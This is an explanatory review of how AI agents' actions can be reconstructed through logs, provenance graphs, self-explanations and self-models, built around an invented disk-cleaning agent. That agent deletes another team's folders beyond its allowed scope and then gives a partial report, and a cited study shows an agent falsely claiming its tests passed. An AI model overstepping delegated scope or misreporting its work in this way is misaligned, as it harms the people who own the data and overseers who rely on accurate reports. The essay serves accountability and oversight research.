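# What an AI agent's self-model must record beyond logs and explanations

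## Four kinds of record an AI agent can leave

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so its text can trigger actions such as editing a file, sending an email or deleting a folder. People give an agent a task and leave it to work. Anyone who later has to find out what it did, repair a mistake or decide who is responsible for damage depends on the records of that work. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) points out that much of that record comes from the agent itself, including the parts that bear on why it acted and whether it had the right to.

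Four kinds of record recur in the research. Telemetry is a log of events, and provenance is a history of where things came from. A self-explanation is the agent's own statement of its reasons. A self-model is a representation of the agent that is repeatedly corrected using evidence and that the agent uses to choose what to do. Engineers and researchers disagree about which of these is enough to understand an agent, correct it, and hold it or the people behind it responsible.

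### How an agent works

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, treats an agent as a language model plus the ordinary software around it, called the scaffold or, by many engineers, the harness. The model understands language, reasons and proposes actions. The scaffold determines what information reaches the model, which actions it can take, where information is stored and how failures are detected.

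*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The scaffold assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the local environment and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists files. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message that reports the work.

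The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Any continuity comes from the scaffold, which, as *Phronix* (2026) explains, selects the memories and instructions that go in front of the model at each step. All of it must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that the model can handle in one call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the constraint as

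C ≥ S + M + T + H + R

where C is the size of the window, S the standing instructions, M the material from memory, T the tool definitions, H the history of the session and R the room left for the model's output. H grows with every tool call while C stays fixed. Codex copes by compaction: past a certain length, the scaffold swaps the history for a shorter list of items that stands in for it.

This matters in two ways when reconstructing what an agent did. An agent's memory is usually text that the scaffold stores and later puts back into the prompt, so a note from Monday can change what the agent does on Wednesday even though the model is the same. When someone asks the agent why it did something, a new model call generates the answer from whatever text the scaffold supplies at that point, which may be a summary if the context has been compacted.

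### What each record answers

Telemetry records what happened. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide to a common standard for monitoring software, defines it as data that a system emits about its behaviour, and a log as a time-stamped message. An agent's telemetry or log consists of the events that its scaffold records as they happen, such as tool calls, results and errors. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard, has fields for the operation, the agent's version, the model and the type of any error. It makes the instructions and messages that went into the model optional, with a warning that they may contain sensitive data. A log can therefore meet the standard without including the text that led to an action.

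*PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), an introduction to the web standard for provenance, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". People use this information to judge the quality of what was produced. An agent's provenance record links an output or action to the inputs, steps and parties behind it. A log can lack such links, since it can list two events next to each other without showing that one fed into the other.

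A self-explanation is the agent's account of why it acted as it did. The agent may give it alongside the action or afterwards. An explanation given afterwards is a post-hoc narrative, and the closing message of a Codex session often contains one. Anyone can get a self-explanation by asking a follow-up question, without special tools or access to the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts this as the main practical advantage of the approach.

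A bare list of tool calls cannot show why an agent made them. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, imagine two runs of an agent that investigates database failures. Both runs make the same call to check the same network component at the same step, but with different intents. In one, the agent is working through the system layer by layer, and in the other it has spotted a telling abbreviation in the error message. The model's own text may reveal the intent, but Vispute and Kadam concede that a stated intent can be a rationalisation after the fact.

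A report can differ from a log in more than length, because the agent writes the report while the scaffold records the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two across 5,115 sessions of coding agents working for real developers. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions in its session. Brevity explains some of that, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. But in one session the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none of them and had only read files and searched the text of the tests.

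A self-model instead describes what the agent is and predicts what it will do. The clearest examples come from robotics. The robot in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) has a learned model of its body's shape, and compares the model's predicted shape with a three-dimensional observation of its current shape. An error much larger than before indicates damage or some other change, and the robot updates the model to match. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes self-modelling in general as building and maintaining a representation of the robot's own dynamics that its sensing and control can use.

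*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) specifies a stored self-model for software agents that is versioned and linked to evidence. Its fields include the agent's identity and history, its goals and declared scope, estimates of its competence, the limits of its knowledge, and its tools and authority. The agent consults this model before acting. Afterwards, it updates the model only from evidence with a traceable origin, and it does not trust an entry just because the language model wrote it.

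*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) counts a record as part of an agent's maintained model if the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. Even a complete log does not count if it is never fed back to the agent. The paper describes the self-models of current language-model agents as fragmentary, often no more than a confidence figure for a single step.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses "self-modeling" for a language model's ability to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change its final answer. The term can mislead because this behavioural self-modelling needs no stored self-model, and a model can do it by any method that gives correct answers. Introspection is a narrower kind of self-knowledge that draws on the system's internal states and not only on what an observer could infer.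 When Zeng and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour better, the gains did not consistently look like introspection.

### A disk-cleaning agent

An invented case shows how the records differ. An engineer tells an agent to free 40 GB on a test server and allows it to delete team A's build folders older than seven days. The agent predicts with 90% confidence that 20 deletions will free 45 GB. It then deletes 23 folders and frees 31 GB.

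Twenty of the folders belong to team A and three to team B. A note that entered the agent's memory two days earlier names all three of team B's folders. The agent leaves alone five other old team B folders on the server, which the note does not mention. In its closing report, the agent states that it removed the folders because they were old.

| Record | Question | Contents in this case |
|---|---|---|
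| Telemetry | What happened? | 23 deletion calls, each with its time, folder path and returned result; any errors; the versions of agent and model |
| Provenance | What did it derive from? | Links from team A's 20 folders to the engineer's instruction, from team B's three to the memory note, and from the note to its source |
| Self-explanation | What does the agent say about why? | The statement that it removed the folders because they were old |
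| Self-model | What is the agent, and what will it do? | Before: the limit to team A's old folders, the recent change to memory, the forecast of 20 deletions and 45 GB at 90%. After: 23 deletions, 31 GB, and a revised estimate of how well the agent predicts such jobs |

These examples assume the records were kept well. A real log might not include the 31 GB, because a message that a deletion succeeded covers only the command, and the state of the disk has to be measured separately. Somebody would also have to compare the folder paths with the instruction to find that three deletions were out of bounds.

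The report is harder to fault, because its reason is true. All 23 folders were old. If the engineer wants to know why these team A folders went and newer ones stayed, age is a good answer. But team B wants to know why three of its old folders went while five stayed, and age can't explain that because all eight were old.

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, calls such questions contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and an answer fails if it explains both equally well. Miller's example is a woman who opens a door because she is hot. That reason answers someone who expected the door to stay shut, but not someone who wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot explains either choice. In the disk case, the memory note distinguishes the three folders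 from the five, which makes it the obvious candidate for the cause. Showing that it made the difference would require a counterfactual test, in which the note is removed and the agent is rerun to see whether the three folders survive.

### Four views of what is enough

One view is that a complete log is enough. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that treats an append-only log as the source of truth and computes the agent's current state from it. The log records changes to the agent's rules as events, along with tool calls, model responses and everything the agent produces. An investigator can rebuild the state at any step, or branch the run there, change something and compare the results. If the disk-cleaning agent ran on such a system, the note, the forecast and the deletions would all be events, and a separate self-model might look like one more thing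 to compute from them.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on responsibility for harm that arises from a combination of parts, each of which passed its own safety review, so that every party can blame another. It calls for provenance that measures each party's causal contribution, traces it through the run, and is available early enough for someone to step in. For the deleted folders, this would mean establishing what the engineer and the source of the note each contributed, and what each could reasonably have foreseen.

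Others would ask the agent to explain its decisions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) proposes the "privileged access hypothesis", which holds that a model trained to explain its own internal computations can do so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. The paper reports that models do not always have this ability at first, but that a small amount of further training lets them describe their internal features faithfully. If such training also works for an agent's decisions, asking the agent might reveal causes that an outside log does not capture.

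The remaining view is that an agent needs a separate self-model, of the kind that *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* specifies. The argument is that a history of the deletions, however good, does not require the agent to predict its own behaviour, check the prediction against the result and act differently next time.

The views differ first on whether an explanation can be coherent but causally false, meaning that it names a cause that did not produce the action. Those who would ask the agent for an explanation rely on training to make its statements match its computations. Vispute and Kadam want the agent to record its intent at each step, but they also put independent recorders on its tool calls because the agent is still the source of those statements. Nakajima would have the investigator branch the run and observe the result.

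The records also differ in how they handle expectations. A log contains the 45 GB forecast only if the agent wrote it down and the scaffold kept it, and the forecast is useful for correction only if somebody compares it with the 31 GB. A self-model of the kind described above routinely keeps estimates of competence and uncertainty. Hu and colleagues instead ask for a record of what each human party knew or should have known before the harm.

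The records also differ in what they show about authority. The agent had technical permission to delete team B's folders, because the server let it, but its delegated scope covered only team A's folders, which were all the engineer had allowed it to delete. A successful deletion is evidence that the agent had permission, but not that it stayed within its scope. Vispute and Kadam put a chain of delegation at the start of each run's record, while *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* includes scope in the self-model but keeps the enforced permissions outside it, where the agent cannot rewrite them.

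The last disagreement concerns internal changes, which are changes to the agent's weights (the numbers that training sets in the model), instructions, memory, tools or context that can alter its behaviour. The note was one such change. Nakajima would count it as an event like any other, and a provenance record would link it to its source. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions work that trains models to report how training changed their weights. A log that identifies the agent only by its version number might show the same number before and after the note arrived.

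## The case for a complete log

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any change in how an agent acts must come from the model's weights, the text the scaffold gave it, the tools it could use, or chance. A scaffold that records which model it called, every prompt it sent and everything that came back has therefore recorded the inputs to every decision. A self-model would be a second description of the same agent, drawn from the same evidence, and it could be wrong or out of date. Its designer would also have to choose its fields in advance, whereas an investigator can search a full log for whatever turns out to matter.

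### How ActiveGraph works

Most agents do not have a log like this. As Nakajima describes them, the objective sits in a prompt, the rules in code and the results in a database, the agent's "memory" is a lossy extract of all of these, and the log is a by-product. ActiveGraph instead treats the log as the primary record and computes the agent's state from it, much as a bank can compute a balance from a list of deposits and withdrawals. This is an established technique called event sourcing.

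Each event in ActiveGraph has an identifier, a type, its content, a timestamp and the name of whatever produced it. Most also point to the event that triggered them. Software processes the events in sequence to build a graph of objects, such as documents and claims, joined by labelled links. Certain changes to this graph trigger pieces of code called behaviours. A behaviour may call the model or a tool, and it adds its results to the log as new events. Those events can trigger other behaviours, so the agent needs no central script.

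In Nakajima's worked example, an agent researches three companies for an investor. One behaviour responds to the goal by creating a company object, another responds to the company object by writing research questions, and another looks for answers. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A reader who doubts a revenue figure in the final memo can follow links back to the document it came from and the model call that extracted it. The demonstration used stored responses instead of live calls, and Nakajima does not test whether agents built this way perform any better.

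The log is append-only, which prevents later edits, but a log is evidence about an agent only if the agent cannot write to it.

### Replaying and rerunning

ActiveGraph stores a language model's responses so that a run can be reproduced exactly, even though the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each complete request, including the messages, the model's identifier and the tool definitions. When a replay reaches a request with the same hash, it uses the stored response instead of calling the model again.

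The code around the model has to behave predictably too. Nakajima's "determinism contract" forbids a behaviour from reading the clock or generating random numbers directly, from relying on shared data that changes between runs, and from contacting the outside world except through tools that the system logs. Nothing enforces these rules when a programmer writes the code, but a strict replay finds violations later by running the behaviours again, comparing each new event with the recorded one and stopping at the first mismatch. The default, permissive replay reuses stored responses where the requests match and makes fresh calls where someone has edited a prompt.

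A successful strict replay shows that the log and the code together reproduce the recorded run, but not that the model would make the same choices again. Nakajima says explicitly that running the agent is not reproducible. An engineer could replay the disk-cleaning job a thousand times and see 23 deletions every time, because the replay reads the model's decisions from storage. If the engineer reran the job with live model calls, the agent might delete only team A's 20 folders.

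To fork a run, the engineer picks an event, and the system copies the log up to that point using stored responses. The run then continues live with whatever change the engineer wants to test. If a run has 200 steps and the change comes at step 150, the system only has to rerun the steps from 150 onwards. It can then list every object and link that differs between the original and the fork. Nakajima suggests that an agent could use forks to test changes to its own rules before adopting them, though nobody has yet built this on ActiveGraph.

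*AgileLog* (2026) offers two kinds of fork for live data streams. A continuous fork keeps receiving new events from the original log, so an agent can mix invented fraudulent transactions with real ones to test a fraud detector. A severed fork stops at a fixed point, which would suit someone reconstructing a past decision.

### What current standards record

ActiveGraph records everything because it cannot run otherwise. For other agents, the contents of the log depend on what the scaffold exports, and the defaults leave out a lot. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers individual operations such as tool calls, recommends recording the tool's name but makes its arguments and result opt-in. For the disk-cleaning job, a log that followed the defaults would show 23 uses of a deletion tool but no folder paths, so nobody could tell from it that three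 of the folders belonged to team B.

Prompts and results can contain sensitive data and can be very large, and regulations may restrict who can see them. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log. In the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, one setting turns on recording of the full content, according to OpenTelemetry's developer guide *Inside the LLM Call*. With the setting off, the telemetry includes data such as model names, token counts and durations. OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are still a draft. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and it had no official release as of 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

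*Agent Runtime Telemetry System* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging much more. It is an individual draft from July 2026, not an adopted standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It would require the software inside an agent to record the inputs and outputs of every step, along with each tool call's parameters, result, status and number of retries. It also recommends logging every time the agent creates, reads, updates or deletes a memory. Such a log would show the note about team B's folders arriving and the agent reading it two days later.

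Wang and colleagues say that such records help people understand why an agent acted, as well as what it did and how. To help explain why, their draft has each model call logged with the context the model received, the decision it produced and a label such as "plan" or "decide". This is useful, but it doesn't show which part of the context led to the decision. The draft's method for finding root causes works back through the steps to the earliest one with an abnormal signal, such as high latency, unusual token use or an error. The deletion of team B's folders could have been fast, used a normal number of tokens and raised no errors, in which case these signals would not have flagged it.

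### Explanations built from logs

Even a complete log is hard to use, because it can exceed a language model's context window and few people would read it all. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn a log into a structured report and then into a short narrative for ordinary users. People could then get a readable explanation without having to ask the agent for one.

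The method splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, a language model judges from the agent's next action whether the agent is treating a requirement as met, and looks in the log for evidence that the requirement has been met. Every judgement must cite a particular log entry, and ordinary code discards those that don't. The code then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. If the disk-cleaning agent finishes as though it had freed 40 GB, but the log contains no evidence that it did, the method labels that requirement "ungrounded". One weakness is that the method counts the agent's own statements as internal evidence. If the agent had earlier written that it had freed enough space, the label would be "self grounded", which the method treats as a match between behaviour and evidence.

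Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 runs by three agents on question-answering tasks. For 32 of the runs, a human annotator built a reference report directly from the log. On average, the method's reports matched the reference on 81.6% of the requirements, compared with 6.1% when the same language model filled in the same form in one go. The second figure is so low partly because a single wrong detail counted as a complete miss for that requirement.

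In human evaluation, 46% of the narratives that a language model wrote directly from the raw log were rated unfaithful to it, though 73% were rated positively for completeness. None of the narratives from the full method was rejected as unfaithful. Among the direct narratives in one sample, another language model acting as judge rated 83% good overall, compared with only 22% in human evaluation. An organisation that generates explanations from its logs with a single prompt and checks them with a second model could therefore approve many that a careful reader would reject.

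"Faithful" here means faithful to the log, and Vineis and colleagues stress that their method can explain only what the log contains. The log's contents also seem to affect the reports' scores, which were 0.904 and 0.842 for the two agents whose logs included explicit tool calls, and 0.644 for an agent whose published traces mostly contained its reasoning. The 0.644 figure rests on eight runs, however. For the disk-cleaning agent, the method could accurately report that the agent read a note naming three folders and then deleted them, but it has no step that tests whether the agent deleted them because of the note.

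### The objection from expert systems

Engineers faced a version of this problem more than forty years ago with expert systems, programs that gave advice by following human-written rules. These programs could log every rule they applied, and the rules were written in readable code, so a trace should have explained their behavior far better than it explains a language model's.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, studied a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. If a patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program set a reduction factor of 0.75 for the dose. It could report this by translating its code and trace into English, but it could not explain the reason for the rule. High calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its rhythm, and so does digitalis. The programmers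 used this fact to write the rule, but the program didn't need it to run. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder.

Users ran into this gap in informal trials in 1979, when medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis, but the program's explanation routines could not produce that explanation. Their output did include bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to a list, that were likely to confuse a doctor.

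MYCIN, a program that advised on treating infections, had the same problem. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) describes the puzzle that began the analysis, a simple rule about the antibiotic tetracycline and young children. Doctors avoid the drug in young children because it can permanently stain developing teeth, but someone could understand every word of the rule without learning that. Another MYCIN rule recommended two antibiotics together without stating that they reinforce each other against a serious infection. A trace could show that either rule had fired, but not why anyone should follow it.

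Swartout's remedy was to record more. In *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), an automatic programmer writes the advice program from a set of medical facts and a set of general methods, and records how it derived each part. When a doctor asks for a justification, the system looks it up in that record. A defender of the log can fairly say that this record is also a log, covering the program's design as well as its use.

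But a language model has no comparable design record. Its tendency to act on a note in memory came from training, not from stated principles, and even a full record of the training data would not list the reasons for it. An engineer could write a justification afterwards, but Clancey came to regard even the justifications for expert-system rules as "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

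### Forking the disk-cleaning run

Defenders of a complete log can best reply that an investigator who can fork a run does not need the agent's reasons in the log, because an experiment can show what made the difference. In the disk-cleaning case, the engineer would fork the run just before the agent's first model call, delete the note from memory and let the agent proceed. Forking from the note's arrival two days earlier would be worse because it would rerun all the work in between, which could change for unrelated reasons.

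A single fork without the note would not show whether the note caused the deletions. Removing the note changes the prompt, so the stored responses no longer apply and the model has to generate new ones. Team B's folders might then survive by chance. The original run is not a proper comparison because replaying it always gives the same result. The engineer needs several live forks with the note and several without. If the three folders disappeared in nine out of ten forks with the note and in none out of ten without it, that would be strong evidence that the note caused the deletions.

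The forks also need a server to run on. The log contains the server's replies to the agent but not the server itself, and the original run has already deleted the folders. Nakajima acknowledges that when a tool changes the outside world, the change is real the first time, and only the record can be replayed. The engineer would have to restore the server from a backup or build a copy with the same folders, owners and dates. The engineer would also need the same version of the model. If its provider had withdrawn it, the experiment would test a different agent.

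The engineer suspected the note because it lists exactly the three folders that the agent shouldn't have touched, not because anything in the log marked it as a possible cause. In a run with hundreds of steps, the cause might be a phrase in a long tool result, and testing each candidate requires its own set of forks. Some causes also work only in combination. The agent might have deleted the folders because they were both listed in the note and old, in which case removing either fact would save them.

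Even a clear result would leave part of Swartout's question open, because the forks would show that the note led to the deletions but not why the agent treated it as permission to delete another team's files. The engineer could vary the note's wording, its source and the folders it names to learn which notes the agent acts on, and use that to predict how the agent will behave next time. If the agent consulted that prediction before its next job and revised it afterwards, it would be using a self-model, even though every entry in it had been computed from the log.

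## The case for provenance records

Team B has lost three folders and wants to know who wrote the note, how it got into the agent's memory, and who was running the agent. A prediction of how the agent will treat notes next month would not help much. The agent may be unable to answer these questions even if it understands its own reasoning perfectly, because a note reaches the model as a few lines of text that may not name their author.

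The strongest argument for putting provenance ahead of self-knowledge is accountability. An agent cannot pay for lost work or be fired over it, so holding someone responsible means tracing the action back to people and organisations. The scaffold can record that path while the agent works, whether or not the agent later gives an honest account of itself.

### The disk-cleaning run as a PROV graph

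The standard vocabulary for such records is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. An AI agent is therefore one of the PROV agents in its own record.

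Relations link these types. An activity "used" its inputs, an output "was generated by" an activity, and one agent "acted on behalf of" another. Something that ceased to exist "was invalidated by" an activity, which W3C illustrates with a Picasso painting lost in a plane crash.

Suppose that the note in the disk-cleaning case summarises a message that someone posted two days before the job. The main links would be these:

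| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Message | was attributed to | its author |
| Memory note | was derived from | message |
| Cleaning run | used | engineer's instruction |
| Cleaning run | used | memory note |
| 23 folders | were invalidated by | cleaning run |
| Closing report | was generated by | cleaning run |
| Cleaning run | was associated with | disk-cleaning agent |
| Disk-cleaning agent | acted on behalf of | engineer |

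An investigator can start from one of team B's folders and follow the links to the cleaning run, then to the note, the message and the message's author. They can also follow links from the run to the agent, and from the agent to the engineer. Neither path depends on what the agent says about itself.

### A coding agent that records its runs this way

Aryan and Ekaputra's *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* describes a small coding agent that keeps such a graph. An engine called SPEAR executes a flowchart of the agent's steps, such as running tests, analysing errors and applying a fix. For each action, the software records the tool, the time, the result, any file involved and a link to the previous action. If a policy check blocks an action, it also records the reason and the policy's identifier.

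Prewritten queries then search the graph. A "why" query lists a run's actions in order, with their tools, results and files. A "why-not" query lists blocked actions and why they were blocked. For example, a shell command may have broken a rule against network access. An "impact" query starts from one action and finds others that used the same file. A "what-if" query is unfinished and so far only picks out actions that someone might want to replay.

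Aryan and Ekaputra tested the agent on one task, fixing failing unit tests in a small Python project, with five runs at each of three retry settings. All 15 runs succeeded, with median times of about 4 to 5.5 seconds. Queries typically took 13 to 31 milliseconds, so recording and searching such a graph is practical for a small job. They have not yet tested whether the answers to queries match what happened, whether developers find faults faster than they would with text logs, or which parts of the design matter.

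In the disk-cleaning case, an impact query could help team B by finding other jobs that used the deleted folders. A why query about the last deletion would be less helpful. It would list the earlier deletions in reverse order, because each action links to the one before it. SPEAR uses PROV's "was informed by" relation for these links, but W3C defines that relation as one activity using something that another produced, so following another activity isn't enough. Team B might reasonably ask why five of its old folders survived, but a why-not query would return nothing, because the agent never tried to delete them and so no policy blocked it.

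*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a large job, with dozens of calls and a search over thousands of documents, produces a provenance graph that takes substantial resources to query while the agent is working. One proposed remedy is to keep full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for low-risk ones. However, saving a note to memory looks low-risk at the time, and in this case it is the step the investigator most needs to trace.

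### Dividing responsibility

Hu and colleagues define the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is the run with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. If p could reasonably have foreseen the harm, p's share of responsibility is proportional to κ. Otherwise it is zero. The test is what a reasonably informed person in p's role should have anticipated, so nobody can escape by keeping poor documentation. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, and failed to.

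Suppose team B's folders disappear in 90% of runs with the note and in none without it. The note's author then has a κ of 0.9. So does the engineer, if neutralising the engineer's decisions means the job never starts. They differ in what they could have foreseen. The engineer arguably should have known that the server would let the agent delete any team's files, while the author may have been writing for colleagues, with no idea that an agent would read the note.

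Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical anchor that nobody observes directly. They trained monitors to predict from the early part of a run whether it would fail, and on four sets of agent tasks these did much better than chance. One monitor for web-browsing tasks sorts partial runs into readable states. One of these states, a misdirected search, has a risk score of 0.51 and typically appears a quarter of the way through a run, early enough for someone to step in. Hu and colleagues trace this state to the developer of the search skill, for not limiting what it retrieves. But the score is a forecast of failure, not an estimate of κ, because it does not come from comparing the run with one in which the developer had set those limits.

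Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a standard record for auditors and others, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It has six parts:

- a summary of the plan, including alternatives that the agent rejected
- references to the evidence, with hashes of the sources
- tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and errors
- policies that the run triggered and any disparities between groups of people
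- signatures and timestamps
- estimates of energy and computing use

Before releasing a decision, software checks the packet's signatures, compares its hashes with the log and measures how closely the agent's actions followed its plan. If a check fails, the software alerts a person and rolls the decision back. Raza and colleagues report no trial of the packet. In the disk-cleaning case, the agent planned 20 deletions and made 23, which a strict enough comparison would detect. But the folders would already be gone, and rolling back would require a backup.

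The signatures would still improve on current practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found little reporting of any protection against later changes to the record. Without such protection, people can trust a record only as far as they trust whoever holds it.

### Why an input may not be a cause

In the graph above, the run used both the instruction and the note, and it deleted 23 folders. No link connects team B's three folders to the note in particular. Splitting the run into separate model calls would not help if both were in the prompt for every call. To link those three folders to the note alone, somebody has to decide that the note is why the agent deleted them.

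W3C acknowledges this gap with the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. People would not normally say that the painting derives from that paint. A derivation requires an activity that uses one thing and produces another, but that alone is not sufficient, and PROV does not specify how to establish the rest. *From Agent Traces to Trust* makes a similar distinction for AI agents. A scaffold can log that a step used a memory item, but whether the step depended on it is an inference that needs a replay or some other test. When ordinary code starts a step in response to an event, however, the scaffold can log the trigger directly. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, similarly states that its links record structural relations between records and do not explain why the model acted.

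A missing link can be stronger evidence than a recorded one. If the record is complete and the run had no access to an item, directly or indirectly, that item did not cause the deletions. Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, analysed this for simple, deterministic processes and found that following every link back from a result finds all the actual causes, but also things that made no difference. Picking out only the actual causes is much harder, and no known method can do it quickly in every case. For a language model, the possible causes include everything in the prompt.

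Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, measured how much difference individual inputs make. They had an agent answer 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia. They then deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and reran the search from the same point, for a total of 23,322 observations. They compared the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns with and without the document. Deleting the median document changed none of these, yet a provenance graph would have a "used" link for every document.

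Judging each document by its contents alone would have missed many of the important ones. About 36% of the documents helped the agent but did not improve a model's answer when the model was given only that document and the question. For example, one question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage identifying the governor as Linda Lingle did not mention a party, but it gave the agent the name it needed for its next search. The agent ran with random sampling turned off, which reduces chance differences between runs but doesn't eliminate them.

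### What a rerun without the note would add

Two versions of the disk-cleaning agent could leave the same provenance graph. One deletes team B's three folders because the note lists them. The other misreads the server's ownership labels and would have deleted them even without the note. If the engineer reruns the job without the note, the first agent keeps the folders and the second deletes them. The result also affects who should answer for the loss, because in the second case the note's author has a κ of zero.

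*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a careful version of such a test. The software first replays the recorded actions and checks that every observation matches exactly. It then replaces one action and runs the agent five times from that point. For comparison, it also runs the agent five times from the same point with the original action restored. In the disk-cleaning case, the forks that keep the note would provide this comparison.

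Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames an agent's history for its behaviour should run such a counterfactual, or use an estimator that these experiments have validated. They also want a measurement of how accurately the replay restored the original state, which they say is not reported for any of the existing methods they cite. Reading the transcript is a poor substitute. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the best accuracy at identifying the step responsible for a failure on one benchmark is only about 14%.

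A rerun can also make an input look harmless when it isn't. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a task in which the user authorised two bags of luggage and an outdated preference was for four. The model chose two. When they removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it went back to two. The preference affected the choice only when the better evidence was missing. They found this pattern in 2.4% of comparisons, on tasks that deliberately mixed authorised and unauthorised information. The engineer should therefore also test runs without the limit to team A's folders, to see whether the note then becomes dangerous.

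In another test, Liao and colleagues changed only the label indicating whether a piece of information came from a trusted source. When the information conflicted with the correct action, changing the label altered the model's choice in 5.4% of cases. The engineer could relabel the note in the same way to find out whether the agent takes the note's source into account.

### When the chain of sources is enough

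Defenders of provenance can accept this and reply that accountability often doesn't require knowing which input made the difference. W3C gives the example of a student who publishes a web page about a university department. It may matter a lot that the department told the student to publish it, even if it doesn't matter which student did.

This is a good reply for many practical questions. Team B needs to know whom to contact, and the graph identifies the engineer and whoever wrote the message. If the note was wrong, someone should also find every other job that read it. A list that is too long does little harm here, because checking a job that ignored the note might take a few minutes, while missing a job that relied on it could lead to another team losing its files. The chain is also enough where a contract or company rule makes whoever runs an agent answerable for everything it does, because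 the only facts to establish are that this agent deleted the folders and who was running it. Hu and colleagues allow for a similar fallback. Even without full provenance, their method identifies the responsible parties from who developed, deployed or maintained each component.

The chain is not enough when those parties disagree about their shares of the blame. W3C notes that a chain of delegation does not settle who bears responsibility or to what degree, and applying Hu and colleagues' formula requires a comparison with a run that never happened. The chain is also not enough for deciding what to fix. If the agent misread the ownership labels and the engineer responds by deleting the note, the next cleaning job could delete team B's folders again.

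## The case for asking the agent to explain itself

Testing whether the note caused the deletions takes a restored server and perhaps twenty live runs. Asking the agent takes one more model call, and the agent might name a cause that nobody had thought to test.

Language models sometimes leave out the real cause of what they did, or make one up. People who favour self-explanation generally accept this objection, but they argue that developers can train models to explain themselves accurately, using experiments much like the engineer's forks to supply the correct answers. Developers would then run most of the experiments during training, and users could ask questions afterwards.

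### What an accurate self-explanation requires

Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, explains this research programme with the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. Specialists could look for the reasons in the model's internals, but this is slow and hard to do on the largest models. Li wants to train models to answer a doctor's follow-up questions truthfully.

Li's definition of introspection has three parts. The first is self-consistency, meaning the model's description of itself matches what it does or computes. The second is causality. If developers train the diagnostic model to stop deferring to patients' guesses, for example, its explanations should stop citing those guesses. The third is privileged access, meaning the model describes itself better than a second model could with the same resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

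*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses self-consistency as a training objective. For example, a model describes how it handles requests that involve discrimination, and separately responds to some of these requests. It writes the description and the responses without seeing the other, so it cannot make them agree by copying.

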